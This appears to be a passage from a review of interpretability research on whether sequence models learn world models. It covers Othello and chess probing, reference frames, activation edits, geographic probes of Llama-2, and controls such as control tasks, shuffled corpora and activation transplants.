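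Detkov and Thomson used one fixed world for each network, which it could memorise one transition at a time. The grid study used new names in every sequence, which made this impossible and may have encouraged the network to learn how directions combine. That could explain why it could complete loops even though it read a name after every step. The taxi sequences combine a fixed map with hidden intermediate places, which also forces the network to work out where each turn leads.

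The letter-predicting GRU also gets a new arrangement in every sequence. Training a GRU on the named grids, once with new names in each sequence and once with fixed names, would show whether changing the names causes the difference in a recurrent network.

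## Board games and the choice of reference frame

Beckmann and colleagues edited the taxi network's position labels and changed the turns it predicted. Researchers had earlier run this kind of experiment with the board game Othello, where the hidden situation is a whole board instead of one place. One Othello probe failed because it used the wrong reference frame. The researchers tried to decode each disc's colour, but the network had recorded whether the disc belonged to the player whose turn it was.

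### A network that reads only the moves

In Othello, each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs change colour, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who owns a square.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move from such lists. (Li and two of these co-authors later proposed the definition of a learned world model discussed at the start.) The network's 60 tokens stand for the 60 squares that are empty when a game begins. It received no information about the rules, the colours or which squares are neighbours. Researchers still study this network, and *From States to Dynamics* (2026) gives its size as 25.3 million parameters.

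The team trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. The most probable next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases for the first copy and 5.17% for the second, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, they trained another network after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still 0.02%. This rules out memorised move sequences, although different sequences can lead to the same board.

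### Why the linear probe seemed to fail

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error in any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe was a small neural network, so it might have computed the board state itself. Its poor score on the untrained network makes this unlikely. The researchers concluded that the trained network did represent the board, but in a nonlinear form.

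The linear probe's error rate suggests that it detected which squares were occupied, which depends only on whether a move there has already been played, but learned almost nothing about colour. About 53% of the squares in the data were empty. A probe that always distinguished occupied from empty squares but assigned colours at random would be wrong on half of the remaining 47%, or 23.5% of all squares. The linear probe did only slightly better.

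### One square over two turns

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network trained on random games does encode the discs linearly, but as "mine" or "theirs" relative to the player whose turn it is.

Suppose Black opens at C5 and White replies at E6. The disc at C5 is black after each move, but it is "theirs" after the first, when White is to move, and "mine" after the second, when Black is to move. Let r be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let s be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The first two rows below are for the disc at C5, and the other two are for a hypothetical white disc.

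| Disc | Player to move | r | s | r × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| White | White | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A linear probe for colour calculates a score, ar + bs + c, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. In the two rows with a black disc, the scores add up to

(−a − b + c) + (a + b + c) = 2c

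The scores for the white disc also add up to 2c. The first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, so no choice of a, b and c works. A linear probe for ownership needs only r. A nonlinear probe for colour can multiply r by s, which explains why it succeeded.

Nanda and colleagues report that linear probes were 99.6% accurate for ownership, compared with 75.0% for colour. Their baseline for an untrained network, 34% to 37%, is too low to be useful, because always answering "empty" would be right about 53% of the time. Their comparison for whether a square is occupied is more helpful. The probe's accuracy rose from 76.8% before the first attention step, when the network's activity can reflect little more than the latest move and its place in the sequence, to 98.9% after it.

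The relative code suits the game because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players. "Mine" must enclose "theirs", whichever colour each player has. With a colour code, the network would have to use two versions of the rule or convert the colours first. Some of the network's attention heads attend only to every other move, which separates one player's moves from the other's.

### What this means for position codes

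Just as the colour probe's failure didn't show that the network had no record of the board, a failure to decode absolute positions from the letter-predicting network wouldn't show that it has no map. Researchers need to try both reference frames before concluding that it has none.

The comparison between colours and positions has a limit, though. A linear probe can't calculate colour from ownership and turn, because colour is their product. A remembered letter's absolute position is a sum, so a linear probe for it can succeed in either frame.

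The Othello problem recurs in the proposed test on the grid of letters, where a probe has to identify the letter in a fixed corner. In an egocentric map, that corner corresponds to a different entry each time the network moves, just as "black" alternates between "mine" and "theirs".

The test has to include different locations, just as the Othello test had to include both players' turns. If Nanda and colleagues had used only positions with Black to move, "black" and "mine" would have meant the same thing, and both probes would have worked. A colour probe fitted to those positions would have given reversed answers on White's turns.

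### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses the decoded board, Li and colleagues also changed the network's activity. Suppose Black opens at C5. Black then has discs at C5, D4, D5 and E5, and White has one at E4. White can play C4, C6 or E6. If the disc at D4 were white, White could play B6, C6, D6, E6 or F6. When researchers change that disc in the network's activity, a network that uses its record of the board should drop C4 from its predictions and add B6, D6 and F6.

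No legal game can reach the edited board, because White always has exactly one disc after Black's first move. So the network can't have learned the five moves by seeing this board in training. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 unreachable boards of this kind and 1,000 reachable ones.

For each board, they adjusted the network's activity until the nonlinear probe's output showed the new disc, and repeated this in each later layer. If the edited board had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's N most probable moves. The error score counts each mistake twice, once for the illegal move in the network's top N and once for the legal move left out.

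| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's owner by adding a vector | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding a vector | 2.73 | 0.02 |

After the edits to unreachable boards, the network got an average of only 0.03 moves wrong. The probe had learned only to classify discs, so the network itself must have computed how the edits changed the legal moves. This is strong evidence that the network uses the decoded board.

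The last two rows come from Nanda and colleagues, who used a much simpler edit:

x′ = x + αd

Here x is the network's activity, d is the probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty", and α sets the size of the change. The test games presumably stopped sometimes on black's turn and sometimes on white's. If so, the result also supports the relative frame, since a direction for "black" would make a disc the mover's own when black is to move and the opponent's when white is.

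These edits work only if they cover enough layers. When Li and colleagues changed a disc in one layer, the next layer restored the original, probably because the network could use information from the earlier moves. A recurrent network has no direct access to earlier moves, so an edit to its hidden state should be harder to undo. But in a network with several recurrent layers, like the letter-predicting GRU, an unedited layer could still hold the old information.

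The network may not always need the whole board to find the legal moves. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. Most empty squares are legal moves at that stage, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. Editing the network's record of the board still reduced the errors in this part of the game from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may therefore combine a simple rule with its record of the board.

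### Seven language models

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, all of them transformers. It claims 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", a measure it doesn't define. The term suggests that the researchers recovered the board without board labels, but their label-free measurements show only how closely the internal representations of two models can be aligned. The similarity between pairs of models ranged from 72.6% to 97.2%.

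This agreement shows that the models learned similar features from the same kind of data, but not that those features match the board. For example, two models could both learn which squares are neighbours and agree closely without tracking who owns each disc. The measure also can't show whether a model uses the features it shares with the others.

### Forcing illegal moves in chess

Transformers trained on lists of chess moves also predict legal moves reliably. The one in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) does so in 99.8% of cases, and a linear probe can decode the board state from its activations. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested whether such networks still predict legal moves when an opponent tries to make them fail.

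They trained 24 transformers with 86 million parameters each on six sets of games, three with random legal moves and three played by people or chess programs. For each set, they trained one network to predict the next token and another to give equal probability to all legal options. They then trained two more in the same way, but with a linear board probe as part of the training.

In each test, an adversary played White against the network, using only legal moves and starting from ten moves of a training game. In the strongest attack, it chose the move that led the network to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. An attack succeeded if the network's top prediction was an illegal move or the end of a game that wasn't over. The table shows the results for the network trained on next-token prediction with 10 million random games.

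| How the adversary chose its moves | Attack succeeded | Network made an illegal move |
|---|---|---|
| The legal move that the network considered most probable | 17.2% | 6.0% |
| At random | 67.3% | 9.3% |
| To make the board probe as wrong as possible | 54.1% | 13.4% |
| To make an illegal reply as probable as possible | 97.2% | 44.5% |

So more than half of the strongest attack's successes were wrongly predicted endings. Still, forcing an illegal move in 44.5% of games is striking for a network whose moves were legal 99.86% of the time in ordinary games. At that ordinary rate, a game in which it makes 45 moves would have only about a 6% chance of including an illegal move.

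Networks trained on the larger sets of human or computer games seemed more robust only in familiar positions. When Balogh and Jelasity replaced the opening with 60 random moves, the strongest attack succeeded in 86.4% of games against the next-token network trained on 16 million human games, 48 percentage points more than with openings from the training data.

The researchers call a network "sound" if its top prediction is always valid, and they conclude that none of the 24 networks is. A single illegal move is enough to fail this strict standard. Like the compression test on taxi routes, the result shows that the networks' behaviour is not fully consistent with the rules, but not that their record of the board is mostly wrong.

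### Does the chess network use the decoded board?

Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that the decoded board has no causal role in most of their networks' predictions. Their best evidence is that training a network together with a board probe made the board easier to decode but didn't reduce illegal moves. With 10 million random games, joint training raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to almost 100%, but the strongest attack forced an illegal move in 45.2% of games, compared with 44.5% without joint training.

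They also examined the illegal moves that the network made when the adversary tried to confuse the probe. In the network from the table, only 14.4% of these moves would have been legal on the board that the probe decoded. The network made the other 85.6% even though the decoded board ruled them out.

Their other arguments are weaker. They point out that attacking the probe often worked less well than playing at random, but when only illegal moves are counted, it worked better against 11 of the 12 networks trained on random games. They also found that the changes in activity that would most improve the board probe were almost unrelated to those that would most improve the next prediction. But they measured this only in the last layer, where the network may no longer need the board because it has already used the board to choose a move.

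Balogh and Jelasity's probes classified pieces as black or white, so the reference frame could matter here too. These probes were much more accurate than the linear colour probe in Othello, perhaps because colour matters more in chess, where white and black pawns move in opposite directions. A relative probe might still find a code more closely connected to the predictions. Unlike the Othello researchers, Balogh and Jelasity didn't edit the network's representation of the board, so their results don't show whether the network uses the board imperfectly or not at all.

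### The missing recurrent experiment

The evidence that networks use a decoded board comes almost entirely from transformers. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained LSTMs on chess moves, but they tested only the networks' predictions. They wrote each move as its starting and ending squares, such as "f1b5". After 51 to 100 moves of a new game, they gave the network the starting square of the next move and checked whether it predicted a legal ending square.

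| Training games | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 60.2% | 74.0% |
| 50,000 | 73.8% | 92.9% |
| 200,000 | 93.4% | 97.7% |

The LSTM needed more data than the transformer but came close to it with the largest training set, 200,000 games. When Toshniwal and colleagues asked about other pieces that could legally move, the LSTM scored 86.1% and the transformer 91.9%. The LSTM must have kept some information about where the pieces were, but it need not have stored the whole board, because whether an ending square is legal often depends on only one piece and a few squares around it.

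*RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) trained a more recent recurrent network on Othello, but included the board in the input, so the network didn't have to infer it from the moves. Vafa and colleagues trained recurrent networks on Othello moves alone, but their inductive bias probe neither decoded the board directly nor edited it.

We can't infer from the Othello transformer's relative code which code a recurrent network would learn. With a colour code, each move changes only the labels of the new disc and the discs it flips. With a relative code, each change of turn swaps "mine" and "theirs" for every disc, much as every entry of an egocentric map shifts after every jump. A transformer can recompute the labels at each step, whereas a recurrent network has to update its stored labels, although reversing all their signs is a simple operation for it.

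Nanda and colleagues also decoded which discs each move had flipped. They note that a recurrent computation could update the board by applying these changes one after another. One could fit colour and ownership probes to an LSTM trained on Othello moves to see which of the two it encodes. One could then edit its hidden state and continue the game to see whether it carries the changed board from move to move.

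## Place names, co-occurrence and shuffled data

A list of Othello moves doesn't directly show who owns each disc, so a network has to infer this from the moves. Text that mentions Lyon, by contrast, contains many hints about where Lyon is, and a network can learn these hints without ever tracking a location. Researchers have decoded a map of the world from language models, and finding out where such a map comes from requires different controls than Othello does.

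### Latitude and longitude from Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models. They compiled 39,585 names of cities, lakes, buildings and other places whose Wikipedia pages had each been viewed at least 5,000 times over three years. They ran every name through the models and saved the activations at its last token. A linear probe trained on these activations then predicted the latitude and longitude of places left out of its training data.

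On the world map, the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, reached an R² of 0.911, where 1 is perfect and always guessing the average location scores 0. It scored 0.864 for the United States and 0.359 for New York City. A nonlinear probe did only slightly better on the world map, at 0.926. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) had tried to predict coordinates from much smaller models and concluded that they held limited geographic information.

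Gurnee and Tegmark raise an objection to their own result. Suppose the activations contain only a separate feature for each country. The probe could multiply the "France" feature by 46 to get a latitude and by 2 to get a longitude, which would put every French town at the centre of France. The model would then represent only which country a place is in, and the layout of the countries would come from the coordinates the researchers gave the probe.

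To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of all predicted locations that were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error was 0.071 with the country included and 0.164 without it. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map but in the wrong place. The result counts against separate, unrelated country features, but as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge, it doesn't exclude features for larger regions. A feature for southern Europe would help the probe place Portugal even if it had never been trained on a Portuguese town.

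They also looked for evidence that the model uses the information. When they set single "space neurons" in the smallest model to zero, the loss rose most for words that depend on geography. For one neuron, the word was often "Europe". This suggests that the neuron matters for such predictions, but a neuron that encodes only a place's continent would produce the same result. Changing the value of a "time neuron" changed the decade the model predicted for a song, film or book. They didn't report an equivalent experiment that changed where the model places a city.

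### The same map from fixed word vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, applied the same kind of probe to the same places, but to static word vectors instead of a language model's activations. A static word vector is a list of numbers learned from the words that occur near a given word, and it is the same in every sentence. For a name with several words, he averaged the words' vectors. He also tested vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas.

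| Source of the vectors | R² (latitude / longitude) | Correlation with latitude within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 | 3,480 km |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.12 | 3,038 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, whole entries | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B (language model) | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B (language model) | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 | 758 km |

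The simplest word vectors account for about half the variance in the coordinates, and the vectors for Wikipedia entries match Pythia, one of the language models, on R². The Wikipedia vectors have an advantage, because Barenholtz supplied the identity of each place, which a language model has to infer from the name. Pythia's typical error is only half as large as theirs, so it must make more very large errors to end up with the same R².

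Most of the variance in location is between countries. Guessing that each place lies at the average location of the other places in its country would give an R² of about 0.96, higher than for any of the models. Llama-2's lead over the word vectors therefore comes mainly from assigning places to the right country.

Another of Barenholtz's tests suggests that Llama-2 also contains information about where places lie within their countries. He removed everything in its activations that a linear function of the country could predict, then trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe ordered places within countries better than the original had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe had evidently captured mainly the differences between countries. When he also removed what the static vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39.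 Static vectors therefore don't explain most of the ordering within countries, although richer word associations still could.

Every probe failed on a continent left out of its training data, with R² below zero, which is worse than guessing the average. With the Americas left out, the median error in longitude for Llama-2 was 152 degrees. This is evidence against a flat map that a probe could extend in a straight line, but the model could still have a curved one.

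Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack world models. He recommends that researchers report, with every decoding result, how well static vectors score on the same items. A model that beats this baseline must contain information that those particular vectors lack, but it may be more of the same kind of information that they contain.

### How co-occurrence produces a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word vectors contain geography at all. Texts tend to mention nearby places together. The usual measure of this is the pointwise mutual information,

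PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

where P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. It is positive if two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Common methods for learning word vectors approximately choose them so that the product of two vectors matches this value. Places that often appear together therefore get similar vectors.

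An example with four towns along a road shows how to get a coordinate from similarity. Suppose each town's association with itself is 1, and the association halves with every step along the road.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| **B** | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **C** | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| **D** | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

The components of the word vectors come from the table's eigenvectors, the patterns that multiplying by the table only rescales. The strongest pattern has the same sign for all four towns and reflects what they have in common. The second is (2, 1, −1, −2). For town A, multiplying gives 2 + 1/2 − 1/4 − 2/8 = 2, its original value, and the same holds for the other towns. The values of this component put the towns in their order along the road. The spacing is slightly uneven, but a linear probe can correct it by adding a little of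 a weaker pattern, (1, −2, 2, −1).

This calculation doesn't follow a traveller or update a location, and it has no origin. Karkada and colleagues point out that if co-occurrence depends only on distance, shifting or rotating all the places leaves the table unchanged. The equator and the Greenwich meridian enter only through the labels used to train the probe. So even a perfect probe for latitude wouldn't show that a language model represents positions relative to a fixed point.

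They tested the theory on the 48 contiguous US states. They assumed that the association between two states falls exponentially with distance, and calculated the strongest patterns this would produce across the map. Word vectors trained on Wikipedia showed similar slowly varying patterns, and so did the activations of a language model, Gemma 2 2B. In this theory, the resulting map is a curved sheet, which may help explain why Barenholtz's linear probes couldn't extend it to an unseen continent.

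Deleting the sentences that mention two places together might not remove the map. Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between the names of months, and the months' vectors still formed a circle in the right order. Other words, such as "ski", carry information about the season and link the months indirectly. Karkada and colleagues expect the same for geography. Barenholtz's word lists fit this expectation, because the names of eastern places were more similar to British spellings such as "learnt", and the names of western places were more similar to those of American universities.

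### Why a list of moves gives no such map

Co-occurrence can't give nearby squares similar vectors when the tokens are only moves, because no token names a square. "Right" has a single vector, and a walker can move right from almost any square. That vector therefore carries no more information about position than the latest move does, and the input-only baseline already measures that. A network could get the position by adding up the vectors of all the moves, but it would then be doing path integration.

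The letters given to the letter-predicting network are a kind of place name, but a program put them in new places in every scene. Across training, "m" is no more likely to be near "c" than near "f", so the weights can't contain a map of the alphabet. In the grid experiments with transformers, new names in every sequence have the same effect. The Manhattan taxi network could learn part of a map from which names occur together, because each sequence names its origin and destination in a city that never changes.

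A related problem arises when sentences state positions in words, because a probe may be decoding the words themselves. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a language model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and decoded the relation almost perfectly. After they reduced the activity to a few dimensions, the activity for "above and right" closely matched the sum of the activity for "above" and for "right" (a similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.39 in the full space). But since the sentence contains both words, a probe of the averaged word vectors is needed to show how much can be decoded from the words alone.

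### Random labels and selectivity

A probe can also score well because it has learned the labels by itself. Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, every distinct word gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs. If the real task is to identify parts of speech, "run" might get the label "adjective" in every sentence. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

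selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that identified parts of speech with 94.28% accuracy and the random labels of a control task with 74.48%, a selectivity of 19.80 percentage points. A probe with the same accuracy on the real task but only 50% on the control task would have a selectivity of 44.28 points, and would rely less on memorisation. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

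The same paper argues that low selectivity may be due to the activations rather than the probe. A random label depends only on the word's identity, so if the activations identify the word clearly, even a weak probe can learn the random labels.

High selectivity can also mislead, because it isn't enough to establish a map. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes it as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. A control for place names would give each name random coordinates. No probe could then predict the coordinates of a name it hadn't seen, so R² would be about zero and selectivity would equal the ordinary score, about 0.9 for Llama-2 and 0.5 for GloVe. This control rules out memorisation by the probe, but it doesn't rule out co-occurrence as the source of the score.

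A more useful control task would address the country objection by giving each *country* a random location, assigning all its places to that location, and fitting a new probe. If the probe did about as well on these random locations as on the real ones, country membership would be enough to explain its success. For the letter-predicting network, one could give each of the pentagon's 30 jumps a random position label. A perfect score would confirm that the probe can get its answers from the current jump alone.

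### Training on shuffled data

Control tasks change the labels but not the network. Another approach is to train new networks on damaged data and see which results disappear. A small study of seven domains, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, trained transformers on three versions of each corpus. The sequences "A B C" and "X Y Z" illustrate how the versions differ.

| Corpus | Example | What survives |
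|---|---|---|
| Real | A B C / X Y Z | everything |
| Shuffled within sequences | C A B / Y Z X | how common each token is, and which tokens share a sequence |
| Shuffled globally | Y A Z / C X B | how common each token is |

If a result persists after the global shuffle, token frequency or the network's design is enough to explain it. If it persists after the shuffle within sequences but not the global one, it depends on which tokens occur together. If it appears only with the real corpus, it depends on token order. That dependence could reflect only which token tends to follow which, so the shuffles alone can't establish that a network tracks a situation.

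The study deserves caution. It has a single author, who reports that the implementation was "very heavily AI-assisted", and it has not been peer reviewed. Its networks are tiny, with 270,000 to 13 million parameters. The Othello network predicted a legal move only 82.2% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for the original network trained on random games.

The author ran the comparison on aircraft data, where the tokens recorded changes in a plane's movement and the hidden quantity was whether the plane was climbing, cruising or descending. To test whether the network used this quantity, the author copied activity from one sequence into another. The effect was 0.47 with the real corpus, 0.31 after shuffling within flights and zero after the global shuffle, so about two-thirds of the effect didn't require the order of the tokens within a flight.

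For the random walkers, shuffling within sequences would be useless as a control. Reordering the moves in one of Walker L's walks gives an equally likely walk that also returns to the start, so the shuffled corpus has exactly the same statistics as the real one. A global shuffle would be informative because it would turn the walks into independent moves, each with a probability of 1/4, and tracking the position would no longer help the network predict anything. If a probe still recovered the position as well as before, its success couldn't be evidence that prediction had led the network to learn the position.

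### Transplants in city networks

The same author trained networks on routes through London, Manhattan and Boston in which the tokens named places in the street network. A probe had to decode each place's square on a grid of the city, including for places left out of the probe's training. It scored 0.51 to 0.55 higher on the trained networks than on an untrained one, but only 0.01 higher after the global shuffle. Taken alone, these figures look like good evidence that the network tracks its location.

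In an activation transplant, the experimenter takes the network's activity after one sequence, inserts it while the network reads another, and checks whether the network continues as if it had read the first. A successful transplant shows that the inserted activity affects the output. But it copies everything in that activity at once, so it doesn't show which part has the effect.

In the city networks, the effect of a transplant was 0.94, and about 0.74 of this was already present in the embedding table, the list of fixed vectors that the network looks up for its input tokens before combining them. Replacing a vector there amounts to replacing the name of the current place, and the name alone largely determines which places can come next. The author attributes the city result to co-occurrence. This plausibly explains the probe's success with unseen places, since neighbouring places would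 get similar vectors. The transplant would work even without that similarity, as long as different places had different vectors.

Repeating a transplant at the embedding table is therefore a good control wherever tokens name places. In a network that reads only moves, this control would replace "left" with "right" and change the position by at most two squares. Any larger effect would have to come from activity the network built up over the sequence.

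### Two predictions made in advance

The author recorded predictions for two of the seven domains in a public code repository before training the networks. This practice, called pre-registration, prevents researchers from adjusting a hypothesis or threshold after seeing the results. The hypothesis was that a network represents a quantity only if predicting the next token requires it.

In the first domain, a network predicted paths through mazes of 8 × 8 cells. The next step depends on the current cell and the goal, so the author predicted that the starting cell would hardly be decodable late in the path, with an advantage of at most 0.10 over an untrained network. The advantage was 0.15. Networks may keep information that is useful at other steps, as Walker O's did, and the starting cell is useful at the first step because it is then the current cell.

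The author then revised the hypothesis to allow transformers to copy distinctive early inputs forward, and tested it on web-server logs from 1995. The revised hypothesis correctly predicted that the size of the first response in a session would remain decodable. It also predicted that a running count of large responses would not be decodable, but the count's advantage was 0.29, or 0.22 with a stricter control, above the threshold, which was again 0.10.

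Because the author published the thresholds in advance, these failures are more informative than a success explained afterwards would have been. But pre-registration doesn't rule out simpler explanations of what a probe decodes, and the author added the stricter control only after seeing the first result. It is also unclear how much the log network had learned. The post reports nearly the same prediction error for all three corpora, so there is no sign that the order of the requests helped the network.

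### Targets that grow with the step number

The stricter control was necessary because a running count rises as a sequence goes on. A network that recorded only the step number would therefore contain a rough estimate of the count.

A random walker shows how good that estimate can be. Suppose each move is "right" with probability 1/4, and a probe has to count the "right" moves so far. The best guess from the step number t is t/4. Over all the steps of a 20-step walk, this guess has an R² of 0.51, and over 100 steps it has an R² of 0.85, although it ignores every move. The step number is less useful for predicting the walker's position. "Right" and "left" cancel on average, so in an unrestricted walk the step number gives no information about which side of the start the walker is on. It does help predict the *distance* from the start, which tends to grow.

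An untrained-network baseline doesn't solve this problem, because training can make the step number easier to decode, as it did for the log network in the seven-domain study. One remedy is to fit and test the probe at a single step, so that the step number is constant. Another is to subtract the part of the count that the step number predicts and decode the rest. The advantage stayed above the threshold with both. Neither remedy rules out that the probe relies on a trace of the last few tokens, which can also reveal much of a short count.

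Researchers can also design a control task that preserves the link between step number and label. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole label series between sequences, so each step keeps its usual range of labels but the labels no longer match the input. On a task that requires tracking nested brackets, the control probe was right 24% of the time, the same as guessing from the step number, while the real probe was right 100% of the time. Neither the step number nor memorisation by the probe can therefore explain the difference. The current token still could, because the swap also breaks its link to the true label.

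*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls to separate these effects. Its probes take a language model's activity at one point in its reasoning and predict whether copying that activity into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with activity from earlier points. One control gives all activity from the same point a single random label, which a probe can learn only by identifying the point. The other shuffles the true labels among examples from the same point. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, so they had learned more than the position in the sequence.

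*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) combines several controls in a task close to path integration. A transformer read sequences of symbols that included a move "a" and its reverse, and linear probes estimated how often each had occurred. The test used only sequences whose current symbol was "b", a third symbol. After rounding, the estimates were exactly right in at least 99.2% of cases. For the count of "a" at step 64, a probe of the embedding was right 9.6% of the time, and a probe fitted to shuffled counts was right 10.2% of the time.

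Testing at a fixed step rules out the step number as an explanation for the probe's success, the embedding control rules out the current symbol, and the shuffled counts rule out chance. The transformer's activity also predicted the separate counts better than the true coordinates and the current symbol did. The transformer had therefore kept more information than its net position, which is the same after five moves forward and three back as after two moves forward. None of these controls shows whether the transformer uses the counts.
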